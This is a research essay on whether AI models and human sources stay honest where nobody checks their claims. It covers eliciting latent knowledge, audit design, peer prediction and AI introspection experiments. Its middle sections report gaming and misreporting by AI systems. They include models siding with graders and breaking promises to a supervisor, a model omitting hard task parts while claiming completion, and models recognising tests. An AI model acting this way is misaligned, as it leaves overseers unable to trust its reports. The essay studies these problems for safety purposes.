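Between mid-2024 and late 2025, the models' test scores also seemed to rise about ten points a year faster than their approval by maintainers. This would support the idea of a growing gap, but the difference was smaller and far from statistically significant among models that were the best available at release.

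### Reporting the truth, or what people would believe

A model may not report the truth even when it has learned it. In 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting a model to report what it has learned when people can't check the answer.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each action it could take, and it may need to track where the diamond is to predict well. People see only the video. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the video will look normal, but the AI's internal calculations may still reflect the theft.

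People could train the AI to answer "Is the diamond still there?" by rewarding correct answers in situations they understand. But two different ways of answering would earn those rewards. A *direct translator* reports what the AI has worked out about the diamond. A *human simulator* reports what it predicts a person watching the video would believe.

| Situation | What a viewer believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
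|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in plain view | It is there | It is there | It is there |
| A thief takes it in plain view | It is gone | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief hides the theft with a picture | It is there | It is gone | It is there |

An AI trained to say what is true and one trained to say what people judge to be true will differ only when people are wrong. We therefore can't tell which one training has produced from cases that people judge correctly, however many we check. Goodman's "grue" raises the same problem, because every emerald examined so far fits both "green" and "grue".

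Mistakes in the training answers make training favour the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose people label 10,000 situations and a hidden theft fools them in 50. The simulator will match every label, but the translator will fail to match those 50. With 100,000 labels of the same quality, the translator will fail to match 500. If people discard every situation that might have fooled them, both will match all the remaining labels, so careful labelling can remove the simulator's advantage but can't make training favour the translator.

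Something other than the labels must determine which is learned. The AI might learn the translator because it has already worked out where the diamond is, and reporting this might take less computation than also simulating a person's reasoning. But the AI may not represent the world in terms of objects like diamonds, and translating its calculations into human concepts could be complicated. Predicting what people would say may be easier for a model that has learned from human writing.

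Christiano and colleagues considered ways to favour the translator, such as penalising answers that take a lot of computation. For each one, they could describe a situation in which training might still produce the human simulator. But they wanted a method that would work in every situation they could think of, so these counterexamples don't show that human simulators are likely in practice.

The weak-to-strong experiments described earlier partly support both expectations. The strong models often did better than their teachers, but they began to copy the teachers' mistakes when training went on too long.

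### Siding with the grader

Models can also learn to aim directly for the grader's approval. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a user asks for an odd number, but a stray note mentions a grader that rewards even ones, and the model gives an even number.

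Such behaviour usually doesn't show, because a model that follows its grader acts the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs by training them on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward finishing the task no matter what and that OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its programming task.

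They tried this on two versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed graders reward finishing | Believed graders reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When these models expected a reward for honesty, the late version kept its promise 91% of the time and the early version 76%, so someone who tested them only under that condition would have preferred the late version. But when the models expected a reward for finishing the task, the late version was far less honest than the early one.

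*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, explains why the researchers gave graders and leaders opposite preferences. A model that learns only that graders like a certain style of code might adopt it because it assumes that users like it too. The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to please either users, graders or OpenAI's leaders, and on a short programming task it identified the right party each time. A model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests sided with graders much more than the original model did.

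These results don't show how the finished o3 behaved, because its developers trained it further before release. The strength of the trend also varied by task. The experiments compared different beliefs about what graders reward, so they didn't test what happens when a model believes nobody is grading. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking models to be unreliable in that case, because they would have no approval to aim for. That seems plausible, though a model might keep the habits that earned approval before.

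### Work that looks finished

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described his experience with two of Anthropic's models. When he gave Claude Opus 4.5 a large task with loose instructions, it often left parts out and then reported that it had finished. For example, when he asked it to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations, it skipped substantial parts without saying so. It tended to skip the parts that were most difficult and hardest to check with a program. Claude Opus 4.6 did this less.

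Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded the models for leaving out parts they might visibly get wrong, and he doubts that they were deliberately sabotaging his work. Suppose a grader takes off a point for each mistake it sees but doesn't notice omissions. A model that attempts all ten parts of a task and gets two wrong will lose two points, but it would lose none if it left those two out and called the work complete.

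This is one person's experience, and Greenblatt didn't count how often the problem occurred. He says his use was unusual, because he gave the models very difficult tasks and often let them run for a long time on their own. Anthropic had published more favourable assessments of both models, and it has since released newer models. Greenblatt thought there was a 70% chance that the problem would be much smaller within a year on tasks like his. But he thought it very likely to persist on tasks so hard to check that experts often disagree about them.

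One reader replied that Greenblatt was too generous, because everything he described would also make sense if the models were trying their hardest to do what their training had rewarded. Another thought that a lack of ability might be the more dangerous problem, because people can see bad behaviour on easy tasks and will try to fix it, but a well-behaved AI could still offer wrong solutions to hard problems without people or the AI itself noticing. A third linked the problem to models inventing facts, and suggested that further training was reducing models' willingness to admit ignorance faster than it was reducing their errors.

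### Inability, habit or choice?

These replies suggest different reasons why an AI might do worse where nobody checks. It may have *lower competence* there and fail despite trying. It may have a *learned display*, a habit of making its work look good whether or not anyone will check it. Or it may show *deliberate selectivity*, using its expectations about checks to decide where to be accurate. All three can produce the same good record on checkable claims, but some observations would be more likely under one than another.

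| Observation | Lower competence | Learned display | Deliberate selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of errors | Roughly even | Mostly flattering | Mostly whatever pays, where it expects no check |
| Effect of expecting a check | Little | Little | Large |
| Effect of brief training with correct marks | Small | Large | Large, but perhaps only where it expects marks |

The direction of a model's errors is the easiest sign to observe. Suppose a model misreports 40 results in its summaries of experiments. If it is merely careless, about half the errors should make the work look better than it was and half worse. If 36 make it look better, carelessness is a poor explanation. But lower competence can also cause lopsided errors, for example if the model reads ambiguous instructions in whatever way is easiest to follow.

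Changing whether the model expects its answers to be checked is more informative. The Danish tax letters did this for people, and Højmark and colleagues did something similar for models. Suppose experts have worked out the answers to 200 difficult questions but haven't published them. A model gets 60% right when it believes nobody will mark its answers, and 85% when it believes experts will. The model could therefore have done better than 60% when it expected no marking. Part of the gain might come from spending longer on each question, so researchers would have to give the model the same time in both cases.

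If the score stays at 60%, researchers could briefly train the model on correct answers to similar questions. A jump to 85% after a few dozen examples would suggest that the model already had the ability but a habit had kept it from using it, while a slow rise would suggest that it was learning something new. Hase and colleagues interpreted their results similarly.

Asking the model can also help. When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 whether it had followed all of his instructions, it typically said at once that it hadn't. It could therefore recognise the omissions, which counts against the idea that it had lost track of them. But its answer doesn't show whether it could have done the missing parts, or whether it had recognised the omissions before he asked.

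Evidence that a model is accurate only where it is checked will usually be stronger than evidence against this. Models sometimes recognise tests and, as Anthropic notes, may behave differently when they do. If a model's score stays the same when checks appear to be absent, checking may not affect its accuracy, or the model may have expected to be checked both times.

The explanations can also be true at the same time. An AI system may hurry over the hardest step of a proof, as many did in First Proof, because it can't prove the step, because graders have rewarded proofs that read smoothly, or because it expects referees not to look closely. A referee could ask for the missing step in full. A correct answer would show that the system could prove the step, at least when asked. Another vague answer would be best explained by lower competence, though a system that had learned to produce convincing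 proofs might also give one.

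## Can checks be designed so that unchecked claims are honest too?

A source that is careful only where it expects a check may be careful everywhere if it can't tell where the checks will fall. For a source that cares only about its own payoff, honesty pays when:

chance of a check × penalty > gain from a false claim

Suppose a builder can gain £200 by billing a client for materials he never used, and a surveyor checks one bill in twenty. If a check always exposes a false bill, any penalty above £4,000 makes honesty the better choice, because 5% of £4,000 is £200. If a check exposes only half of the false bills, the penalty must exceed £8,000.

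Deterring a source from dishonesty can take far more checks than measuring its accuracy, because deterrence depends on the share of claims checked. With 100 random checks, each claim has a 1.7% chance of being checked in a pool of 6,000 and a 0.0017% chance in a pool of six million, so the penalty would have to be 1,000 times as large in the bigger pool to deter equally well.

If the builder knows that nobody will check a particular bill, the left side of the condition is zero for any finite penalty. Suppose he sends 1,000 bills, the surveyor checks 50, and the penalty is £5,000. If he can't tell which 50 she will check, he expects to pay £250 in penalties for each false bill, so he sends none. If he finds out in advance, he can be honest on those 50 and gain £190,000 from the other 950. In both cases, all 50 bills the surveyor checks are correct.

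One approach is to keep the source from knowing, when it makes a claim, whether that claim will be checked. This can protect even claims that nobody could check. Suppose a client sends a translator 100 documents and already has trusted translations of ten. If the translator doesn't know which ten, each document has a 10% chance, as far as she can tell, of being one the client can check, so she has reason to be careful with all 100. But if she works out that the client has translations only of the older documents, she can be careless with the recent ones without being caught.

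Another remedy is to make later verification more likely, for example by keeping records and holding back part of the payment. It must still be possible to penalize the source when the truth comes out. If a forecast has a 40% chance of being settled within five years, and the forecaster has a 50% chance of still being in business then, the chance of a penalty is only 20%.

### Announced audits

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested how much difference an expected check makes in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Each village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, a member of Olken's survey team told a randomly chosen group of villages that government auditors would certainly come. The audit agency later confirmed this by letter.

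To find out how much money went missing, engineers dug holes at ten random places in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Nobody had told the villagers about this survey in advance. Olken also built four short test roads to learn how much material disappears during honest construction.

In villages that weren't promised an audit, 27.7% of reported road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected one. The estimated reduction ranged from about five to nine percentage points, depending on the statistical method. The reduction was similar in villages the auditors hadn't yet visited when the engineers took their measurements, so the expectation of an audit seems to have caused it.

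Almost all of the missing money came from overstated quantities. Villages reported prices accurately, even when no audit had been promised. Olken points out that the price of gravel is much easier to verify than the amount that went into a road. Someone who checked only the prices would have judged the accounts honest in villages where more than a quarter of the money was missing. The Danish tax returns showed the same pattern.

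Nearly a fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain, because a serious penalty was much less likely than an audit. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly paperwork problems, such as missing receipts, which didn't prove theft. Village officials were also rarely prosecuted. Olken estimates that the audits reduced missing spending to about 6% in villages where the head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose from a bad report.

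The auditors didn't examine who got jobs on the project. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head became about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on it. Officials may have replaced one way of profiting with another that nobody was checking. They may also have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard, though Olken finds some evidence against this.

### Hidden test questions

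Companies that pay people to label images or text online often mix in *gold questions*, whose answers the company already knows. Workers usually can't tell which questions these are, so a worker who wants to pass has to be careful with all of them.

Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues note in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, citing earlier research, that workers can learn to recognise test questions if the company reuses a small set. Suppose a company repeatedly inserts the same 20 test images among thousands of others. Once a worker has seen all 20, she can take a familiar image as a sign of a test and be certain that the unfamiliar images, which make up nearly all of her work, are not tests.

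The company can avoid this by choosing which answers to check after the worker has given them. An expert can then mark a random sample of real work, so there are no test questions to recognise. This costs more because the expert has to work out the correct answers to new questions each time.

Hettiachchi and colleagues asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to draw a box around every face in a photo. Accuracy fell as the number of faces rose. The researchers tried five standard ways to improve the work, including paying more for photos with more faces, paying bonuses afterwards and splitting up the task. The work improved only with *visible gold*, which regularly showed workers how accurate they had been on test photos. The best version, which tested workers at the start and throughout and added warnings and bonuses, raised accuracy by 7.5% compared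 with no visible gold.

Deterrence can't explain all of the improvement, since people also learn how to do the job from feedback. But adding consequences improved the work further, which suggests that incentives mattered too.

### Honest until it matters

A client who catches an adviser lying may stop trusting him, and that loss of trust can serve as the penalty. Suppose an adviser earns £1,000 a year from a client and expects to keep him for ten more years. If the client were certain to discover a lie, the adviser wouldn't lie to gain £8,000, because he would lose £10,000 in future income. With only two years left, he would lie, because he would lose just £2,000.

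*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a hearer who doesn't know whether an adviser is a friend, who wants what the hearer wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. An enemy may tell the truth about small matters so that the hearer will believe him about a large one. If he could gain £100 by lying today and £50,000 by lying next year, he should tell the truth today. He lies when a lie would gain him more than the hearer's future trust is worth to him.

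A long honest record can therefore be weak evidence of friendship. Suppose a client is 80% sure that her adviser is a friend, and he then tells the truth about 100 small matters. If enemies lied at random about 5% of such matters, an enemy would have only a 0.6% chance of producing this record, and she could be 99.9% sure that he is a friend. But a patient enemy would always produce this record, as a friend would. If all enemies are patient, she should still be 80% sure, however long the record grows.

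Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, had already shown that a small chance that the adviser is a friend can be enough to make an early reputation worth building. If everyone knew that he was an enemy and when the relationship would end, nobody would believe him in the last round. He would then have no reputation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning would apply back to the first round.

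The client can protect herself by splitting a large decision into smaller ones, so that no single lie is worth more to the adviser than the rest of the relationship. She can also hide which questions matter most to her. If she asks about ten investments without telling him how much she plans to put into each, he can't save his one lie for the largest.

### Paying for honesty without knowing the truth

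Some payment schemes try to reward honest answers that nobody can check. In 2004, Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed the *Bayesian truth serum*, which asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It gives a high score to answers that are more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = ln(share who gave it / share predicted)

Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever cheated in an exam. On average, they predict that 20% will say yes, but 30% say yes. A "yes" answer scores ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, and a "no" answer scores ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. People earn a further score for accurate predictions.

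The scheme relies on people treating their own experience as evidence about others. Someone who has cheated will probably think cheating is more common than the average person does, so she expects "yes" to be surprisingly common. Someone who hasn't cheated expects the same of "no". Each therefore expects to score best by answering truthfully, as long as others do too.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes tests in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items didn't exist, so the researchers could tell when a claim to recognise something was false. The scoring didn't use this information, yet it heavily penalised people who made these false claims. People who were paid according to their scores made fewer of them. However, the method rewards sincerity, so if everyone sincerely believes the same falsehood,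 they will be paid for repeating it.

*Peer prediction* is a broader family of schemes that reward people according to how their reports relate to other people's. In the simplest version, two students mark the same essay and earn points if they agree. They could agree without reading anything by approving every essay. Better versions subtract the rate at which the students' marks match on different essays, so approving everything earns nothing.

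Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, found a weakness in these better versions too. Students can coordinate on something easy to see, such as an essay's length. Suppose half of the essays are good, half are long, and length is unrelated to quality. A student who reads carefully judges an essay correctly 80% of the time, and reading takes effort worth one point. The teacher always judges correctly. Both the peer scheme and the teacher's spot check subtract the rate of agreement on different essays from the rate on the same essay, and award ten points times the result.

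| | Everyone reads carefully | Everyone approves long essays |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with a classmate on the same essay | 68% | 100% |
| Agree with a classmate on different essays | 50% | 50% |
| Average peer reward | 1.8 | 5 |
| Agree with the teacher on the same essay | 80% | 50% |
| Agree with the teacher on different essays | 50% | 50% |
| Average spot-check reward | 3 | 0 |
| Cost of effort | 1 | 0 |

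If the teacher gives a fixed number of points for every unchecked report, reading carefully is worthwhile once she checks more than a third of the essays, because a third of three points is enough to make up for the effort. If she scores unchecked reports by peer prediction instead, students as a group still do better by judging length until she checks at least 68% of the essays, about twice as many.

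Gao and colleagues prove that this happens with every peer-prediction scheme they knew of that doesn't require knowing in advance how people's observations are related. The fixed payment works better because a student's reward doesn't depend on what classmates do, so the teacher only has to make effort worthwhile for each student separately.

The proof concerns how many checks guarantee that honesty is the best strategy, and students may be honest with fewer. In some experiments with peer prediction, people reported truthfully, but in another they settled on uninformative answers. Gao and colleagues report that the fixed-payment scheme worked well over three years in a large class.

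### What counts as a penalty for an AI?

For an AI in training, the penalty is a low score, which makes similar answers less likely. Suppose a false answer scores one point more than a true one when nobody checks it, and 20 points less when somebody does. With a 10% chance of a check, false answers score 1.1 points worse on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20), so training should make them rarer. This works even if the model never considers whether anyone will check. But if it can recognise the checked questions, it scores highest by answering those truthfully and the rest falsely, however large the penalty.

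Developers have an advantage over tax authorities because they control the gain as well as the penalty. A person who hides income keeps the money, whereas a model in training gains only the points its grader awards. Developers can give every unchecked answer the same score, like the teacher who pays a fixed amount for unchecked reports. Training then favors neither true nor false answers among the unchecked ones, so their honesty depends on whether habits from checked answers carry over. If developers instead reward unchecked answers for looking right, they bring back the incentive to please the grader.

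Peer prediction is a possible alternative. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, scored a model's answer by how much it helped a small "expert" model predict another model's answer. If the expert gives the other answer a 10% chance before seeing the first model's answer and a 40% chance after, the score is ln(0.40/0.10), or 1.39. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to deceive, then retrained it to prefer high-scoring answers. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, though the expert was about a sixtieth of the model's size.

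The scores came from four copies of the same model, only one of which the researchers had told to deceive. The test therefore resembles a case where most participants are already honest. Qiu and colleagues say their theorems cover a model that deceives alone, not several that collude. Copies of one model might also make the same mistakes without colluding, and their answers would then predict each other well.

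Some evidence suggests that language models have their own equivalent of essay length. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested ways of getting a model to label data without correct examples of the task. When the task was to identify sexually explicit online comments, all but one method produced labels that matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their explicitness, or better. The methods mostly followed whichever feature was most prominent to the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested an extreme case by counting a poem as better if it mentioned the sun. The method failed because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. Without some correct examples, people can't be sure that a model is applying the standard they have in mind.

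A model's weights usually stay fixed after release, so a user who catches a false answer doesn't penalise that model, though the company may use the example to train the next one. Announcing checks can still affect a released model if training has taught it to respond to them, as the experiments on o3 suggest. The Indonesian officials, by contrast, had careers and reputations to protect.

An adviser like Sobel's who is waiting for one big chance to lie gets it only once, but researchers can give the same apparent chance to 1,000 copies of a model, none of which remembers the others. If the model would lie in 1% of such cases, about ten copies should lie. The test fails if the model can tell that the chance isn't real.

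To avoid that problem, a company can wait until the model has answered and then choose a sample of real conversations to check. A pharmacist could check any drug doses in the sample. But the sample would also contain advice about whether to accept a job, which nobody can fully check. A model can easily tell these two kinds of question apart, and checking more doses would not make the career advice any more likely to be checked.

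## What if nothing in a subject can be checked?

In some subjects, people don't agree on what would count as a check. If two advisers disagree about whether it is wrong to eat meat, no later event will show their client who was right, and there is no answer key that both advisers would accept. The same problem arises when someone asks a chatbot whether it feels anything.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that this makes moral experts hard to identify. She explains why in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's podcast. If a weather app predicts rain within half an hour, anyone can go outside and see whether it was right. But suppose two philosophers disagree about what someone should do because one cares only about the consequences and the other thinks some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. A listener can only use her own moral judgement to decide who is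 right.

McGrath believes that moral questions have right answers and that some people may be unusually good at finding them. But morality lacks an independent check, which she describes, in a passage that Lackey quotes in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, as "one not itself subject to significant controversy". Credentials don't replace this check. The philosopher Peter Singer suggests that moral experts are people who reason well, understand moral concepts and theories, know the relevant facts and have time to think. McGrath replies that attentive students in an introductory course would meet these criteria, and that professors who easily meet them still disagree.

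She concludes that our beliefs on hotly disputed moral questions are not knowledge, because we have no more reason to suspect our opponents of a mistake than ourselves. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, points out an awkward consequence of treating everyone's moral judgement as equally reliable. A person who tentatively sees nothing wrong with human cloning would have to become confident that it is wrong, because a large majority of Americans told pollsters so.

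### Cognitive islands

Many respectable subjects have no test that outsiders can use. Few people can tell a good paper in particle physics from a bad one, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors produce power. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a subject a *cognitive island* if it has neither a test for outsiders nor a link to another subject that has one, so that only experts can recognise other experts. His most likely examples are morality and art.

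The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued in 2007 that moral advice is useless, since the people who need it can't tell who gives it well. Nguyen replies that most people who seek moral advice are already partly competent. They can notice that a friend reaches the same conclusions faster, or keeps raising considerations they had missed and now find important.

This works only for people whose judgement is already fairly good. Suppose a person chooses between two advisers by seeing which one she agrees with more often on yes-or-no moral questions. One adviser is right 90% of the time, the other is right 10% of the time, and everyone's errors are independent. The table shows how often she would agree with each.

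| Her own accuracy | Agreement with the good adviser | Agreement with the bad adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 34% | 66% |

If she is right 70% of the time, she will choose the good adviser and can raise her accuracy to 90% by deferring to him. If she is right 30% of the time, the same method will lead her to the bad adviser and lower her accuracy to 10%. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber* and stresses that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

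McGrath thinks morality differs from other subjects only in degree. Unrest, for example, may be evidence that a society is unjust. But people may also riot against a just reform, so interpreting even this evidence takes some moral judgement.

### Facts, consistency and clear cases

Listeners can check some of what moral judgement depends on, such as knowledge of the facts. Suppose an adviser's verdict on eating fish depends on whether fish feel pain and how much their pain matters. If he is right about the first 70% of the time and the second 60% of the time, and the two are independent, he is right about both 42% of the time. Even if he were always right about whether fish feel pain, he would be right about both only 60% of the time.

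We can also check consistency. If an adviser answers 100 dilemmas, each worded two ways, and contradicts himself on 30 of them, then at least 30 of his 200 answers are wrong, so his accuracy is at most 85%. But an adviser who never contradicts himself could still be wrong about everything. Sherman discusses an argument that many defenders of slavery could have made their views logically consistent.

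A hearer might instead test an adviser on clear cases, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun. Suppose people with good judgement on hard cases give the accepted answer to clear ones 99% of the time, and people with poor judgement 97%. Twenty accepted answers in a row would raise the chance that an adviser has good judgement from 50% to only 60%. A single unacceptable answer would lower it from 50% to 25%. Clear cases are therefore better for ruling advisers out than for choosing among the rest, partly because anyone can learn the accepted answers by imitation.

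Agreement is stronger evidence when the cases are harder and closer to the one at issue. In one of Nguyen's examples, a man knows that he often fails to notice when a joke or costume is racially offensive. He defers to a friend, Jed, whose moral judgement he has found good on other subjects. Nguyen acknowledges that this assumes the parts of morality are connected. The assumption seems reasonable if judging those subjects and judging racial offence both depend on noticing what hurts people. It would be less reasonable if the man wanted Jed's opinion on the rights of people who don't exist yet.

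Evidence about what causes mistakes may carry over to uncheckable subjects better than evidence of success does. McGrath accepts that abolitionists had good reason to think slave owners' financial stake distorted their judgement. Sherman notes that nobody can directly check that such a stake makes moral views less accurate, but people can see that it distorts other views. He extends the argument to dogmatism, since people who refuse to consider objections will rarely correct their mistakes. He thinks most people without these faults support same-sex marriage and equality for women, but this rests on his impression of who has the faults. People also disagree about what counts as an advantage in moral judgement. McGrath suggests that being raised by virtuous people who seldom examine arguments might train it as well as ethics courses do.

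McGrath also proposes a kind of track record. If you have often come round to a friend's view after further thought, you have some reason to think she is right where you still disagree. This assumes that your later views are better than your earlier ones, but they may not be, since a cult leader's followers also come round to his views.

History provides a longer record. Jeremy Bentham was early to argue for taking animals' suffering seriously, and John Stuart Mill was early to argue for women's rights. Both were utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on everyone's wellbeing. McGrath tells Pierson and Gibert that this record gives some support to utilitarians' present views, such as giving weight to future people. But this judges past utilitarians by today's moral opinions, much as Mizrahi judged old theories by current science. A fair count would also include the causes that utilitarians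 got wrong and the record of their rivals.

### Teaching a model to report on itself

People usually learn that someone is in pain by asking. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) considers how to make an AI's self-reports informative. At present a language model may write "I am in pain" simply because its training data contain many people's descriptions of pain. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the same model can play characters who claim to be conscious and characters who deny it.

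Perez and Long propose training a model on questions about itself that researchers can answer, such as how often it will solve problems of a certain kind, whether it wrote a given passage, and which part of the prompt most influenced its answer. The researchers would leave some categories of question out of training and use them as a test. If a model trained on questions about its knowledge also answered questions about its internal processes correctly, that would be some reason to hope that its accuracy extends to questions about pain or desire.

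The researchers would also have to limit the influence of human talk about consciousness. They could remove it from the training data, but it turns up almost everywhere, and a model that had never read about pain might not understand the question. Perez and Long suggest labelling such text instead, so that researchers can ask the model to answer in the style of the unlabelled text. They don't expect this to remove the influence completely.

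They would also train a second copy of the model on similar questions about the outside world. Suppose the copy trained on questions about itself answers "yes" 30% of the time when asked whether it feels pain, and the other copy does so 10% of the time. The odds of a "yes" are then almost four times as high for the first copy. Perez and Long would treat this ratio as a measure of what introspection adds. But training a model to describe itself might also make it more likely to claim feelings, whether or not it has any.

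### Can models detect their own states?

In 2024, Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in imagined situations, such as the second letter of the answer they would give to a prompt. They then trained other models on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly about 49% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly about 32%. Llama seemed to have *privileged access*, a way of knowing about itself that outsiders lack. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that a model could do this by simulating its answer and reading off the second letter, which doesn't require any awareness of its own states.

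Other tests found no such advantage. In 2025, Siyuan Song and colleagues compared 21 models' statements about grammar with the probabilities the models gave to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched a similar model's. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that correctly reported its "temperature", a setting that controls how random its word choices are. But a different model could work out the temperature equally well from the same text.

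In 2025, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues tested language models' reports about their own decisions. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options such as flats or holidays, using randomly chosen weights for features such as natural light and quiet. The training data included the choices but not the weights. When the researchers asked how much each feature mattered, the models' answers correlated at about 0.5 with the true weights. Training the models on correct reports about some decisions raised the correlation for other decisions to about 0.75. It also improved their reports about preferences that the researchers had not instilled. Perez and Long hoped for this kind of transfer, but every test concerned how the model weighed features in a choice.

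In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model could notice a change to its internal state. He recorded the model's activations when a prompt mentioned a word such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added this difference to the model's activations in a new conversation, told the model that someone might have injected a thought, and asked whether it noticed one.

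At the best setting, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. By the rule of three, its false-alarm rate was probably below 3%, so a report that correctly names a concept multiplies the odds of an injection by at least about seven. A denial is much weaker evidence, because the model missed most injections.

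Newer experiments suggest that the ability varies widely with the concept and the prompt. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested Google's Gemma3-27B on 500 concepts and found that it detected 242 of them at least 32% of the time. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen almost always denied injections, although its middle layers contained clear signs of them. When the model first read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. A model's denial may therefore reflect what it has learned to say about itself.

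*Can LLMs Introspect?* objects that a model may detect only that something unusual has happened, as a driver may hear a strange noise without knowing anything about engines. Naming the injected concept requires more than that, but the model might name it just because the injection makes the word more likely. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) partly answers this by finding that the parts of a model that detect such anomalies also help it report signals that arise without an injection.

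The same paper reveals a difficulty for Perez and Long's proposal. When researchers trained a model in the ordinary way to report an internal signal, it learned to give correct answers without using the signal. They fixed this by changing the signal during training, so that only a model that used it would keep answering correctly. They could do this because they knew which signal the report was supposed to describe.

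*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) gives another example of how a correct report can arise. Researchers trained a small model to answer 500 ordinary questions with arbitrary words. It could then predict its first word without having been trained to do so. The paper's explanation is that the model had learned to associate each question with its answer.

Even a report that depends on an internal state may describe the wrong one. *Don't Ask* (2026) studied models' numerical ratings of their own emotional states. Changing a state inside a model moved the model's rating of that state in the expected direction, but the ratings often tracked a different state more closely than the one the model was asked about.

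People also make mistakes about themselves. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed some of them the photo they had rejected. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had chosen it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that such errors don't make all reports equally unreliable, and that researchers have to ask what information each report reflects.

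### From internal states to experience

In Lindsey's experiment, Claude sometimes added that an injected thought felt vivid or intrusive. He could check that the thought was about constellations, because he had put it there, but not that it felt like anything.

Studies that ask about experience directly face the same limit. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) asked models what they were experiencing and used another model to classify whether each answer claimed an experience, but did not test whether the claims were true. Perez and Long suggest checking whether such claims are at least consistent. *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions* (2026) asked questions repeatedly and found that answers varied least on checkable questions, more on unresolvable philosophical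 ones, and most when models described their own experience. This variation makes any single report weaker evidence, although identical answers might just have been memorised.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is conscious, and that a conscious model would say so 80% of the time. If an unconscious model trained on human writing would also say so 60% of the time, a "yes" raises the chance only to 13%. If that false alarm rate were 5%, a "yes" would raise the chance to 64%. Lindsey could measure false alarms by leaving out the injection, but nobody can measure them for consciousness, because there is no set of talking machines that everyone agrees are unconscious. The no-miracles argument has the same problem, since nobody knows how often false theories succeed.

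Accuracy on the checkable questions would extend to this one only if the model used the same ability for both and its words about experience referred to something it has. Experiments can test part of the first condition. If changing a state inside the model changed its reports of pain, and changing other states didn't, the reports would depend on that state. Perez and Long suggest looking for states that are plausibly related to pain, such as a prediction of low reward. But deciding which states are related to pain requires at least a partial theory of pain. People who believe that only living things can be conscious would reject every candidate, and Perez and Long accept that self-reports can't settle that dispute.

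We interpret other people's expressions of pain without a full theory. I say "ouch" when something hurts, and other people have similar bodies and brains, so I can reasonably assume they mean the same by it. A language model is much less similar to me, and it would have learned the word from human writing whether or not anything hurt it.

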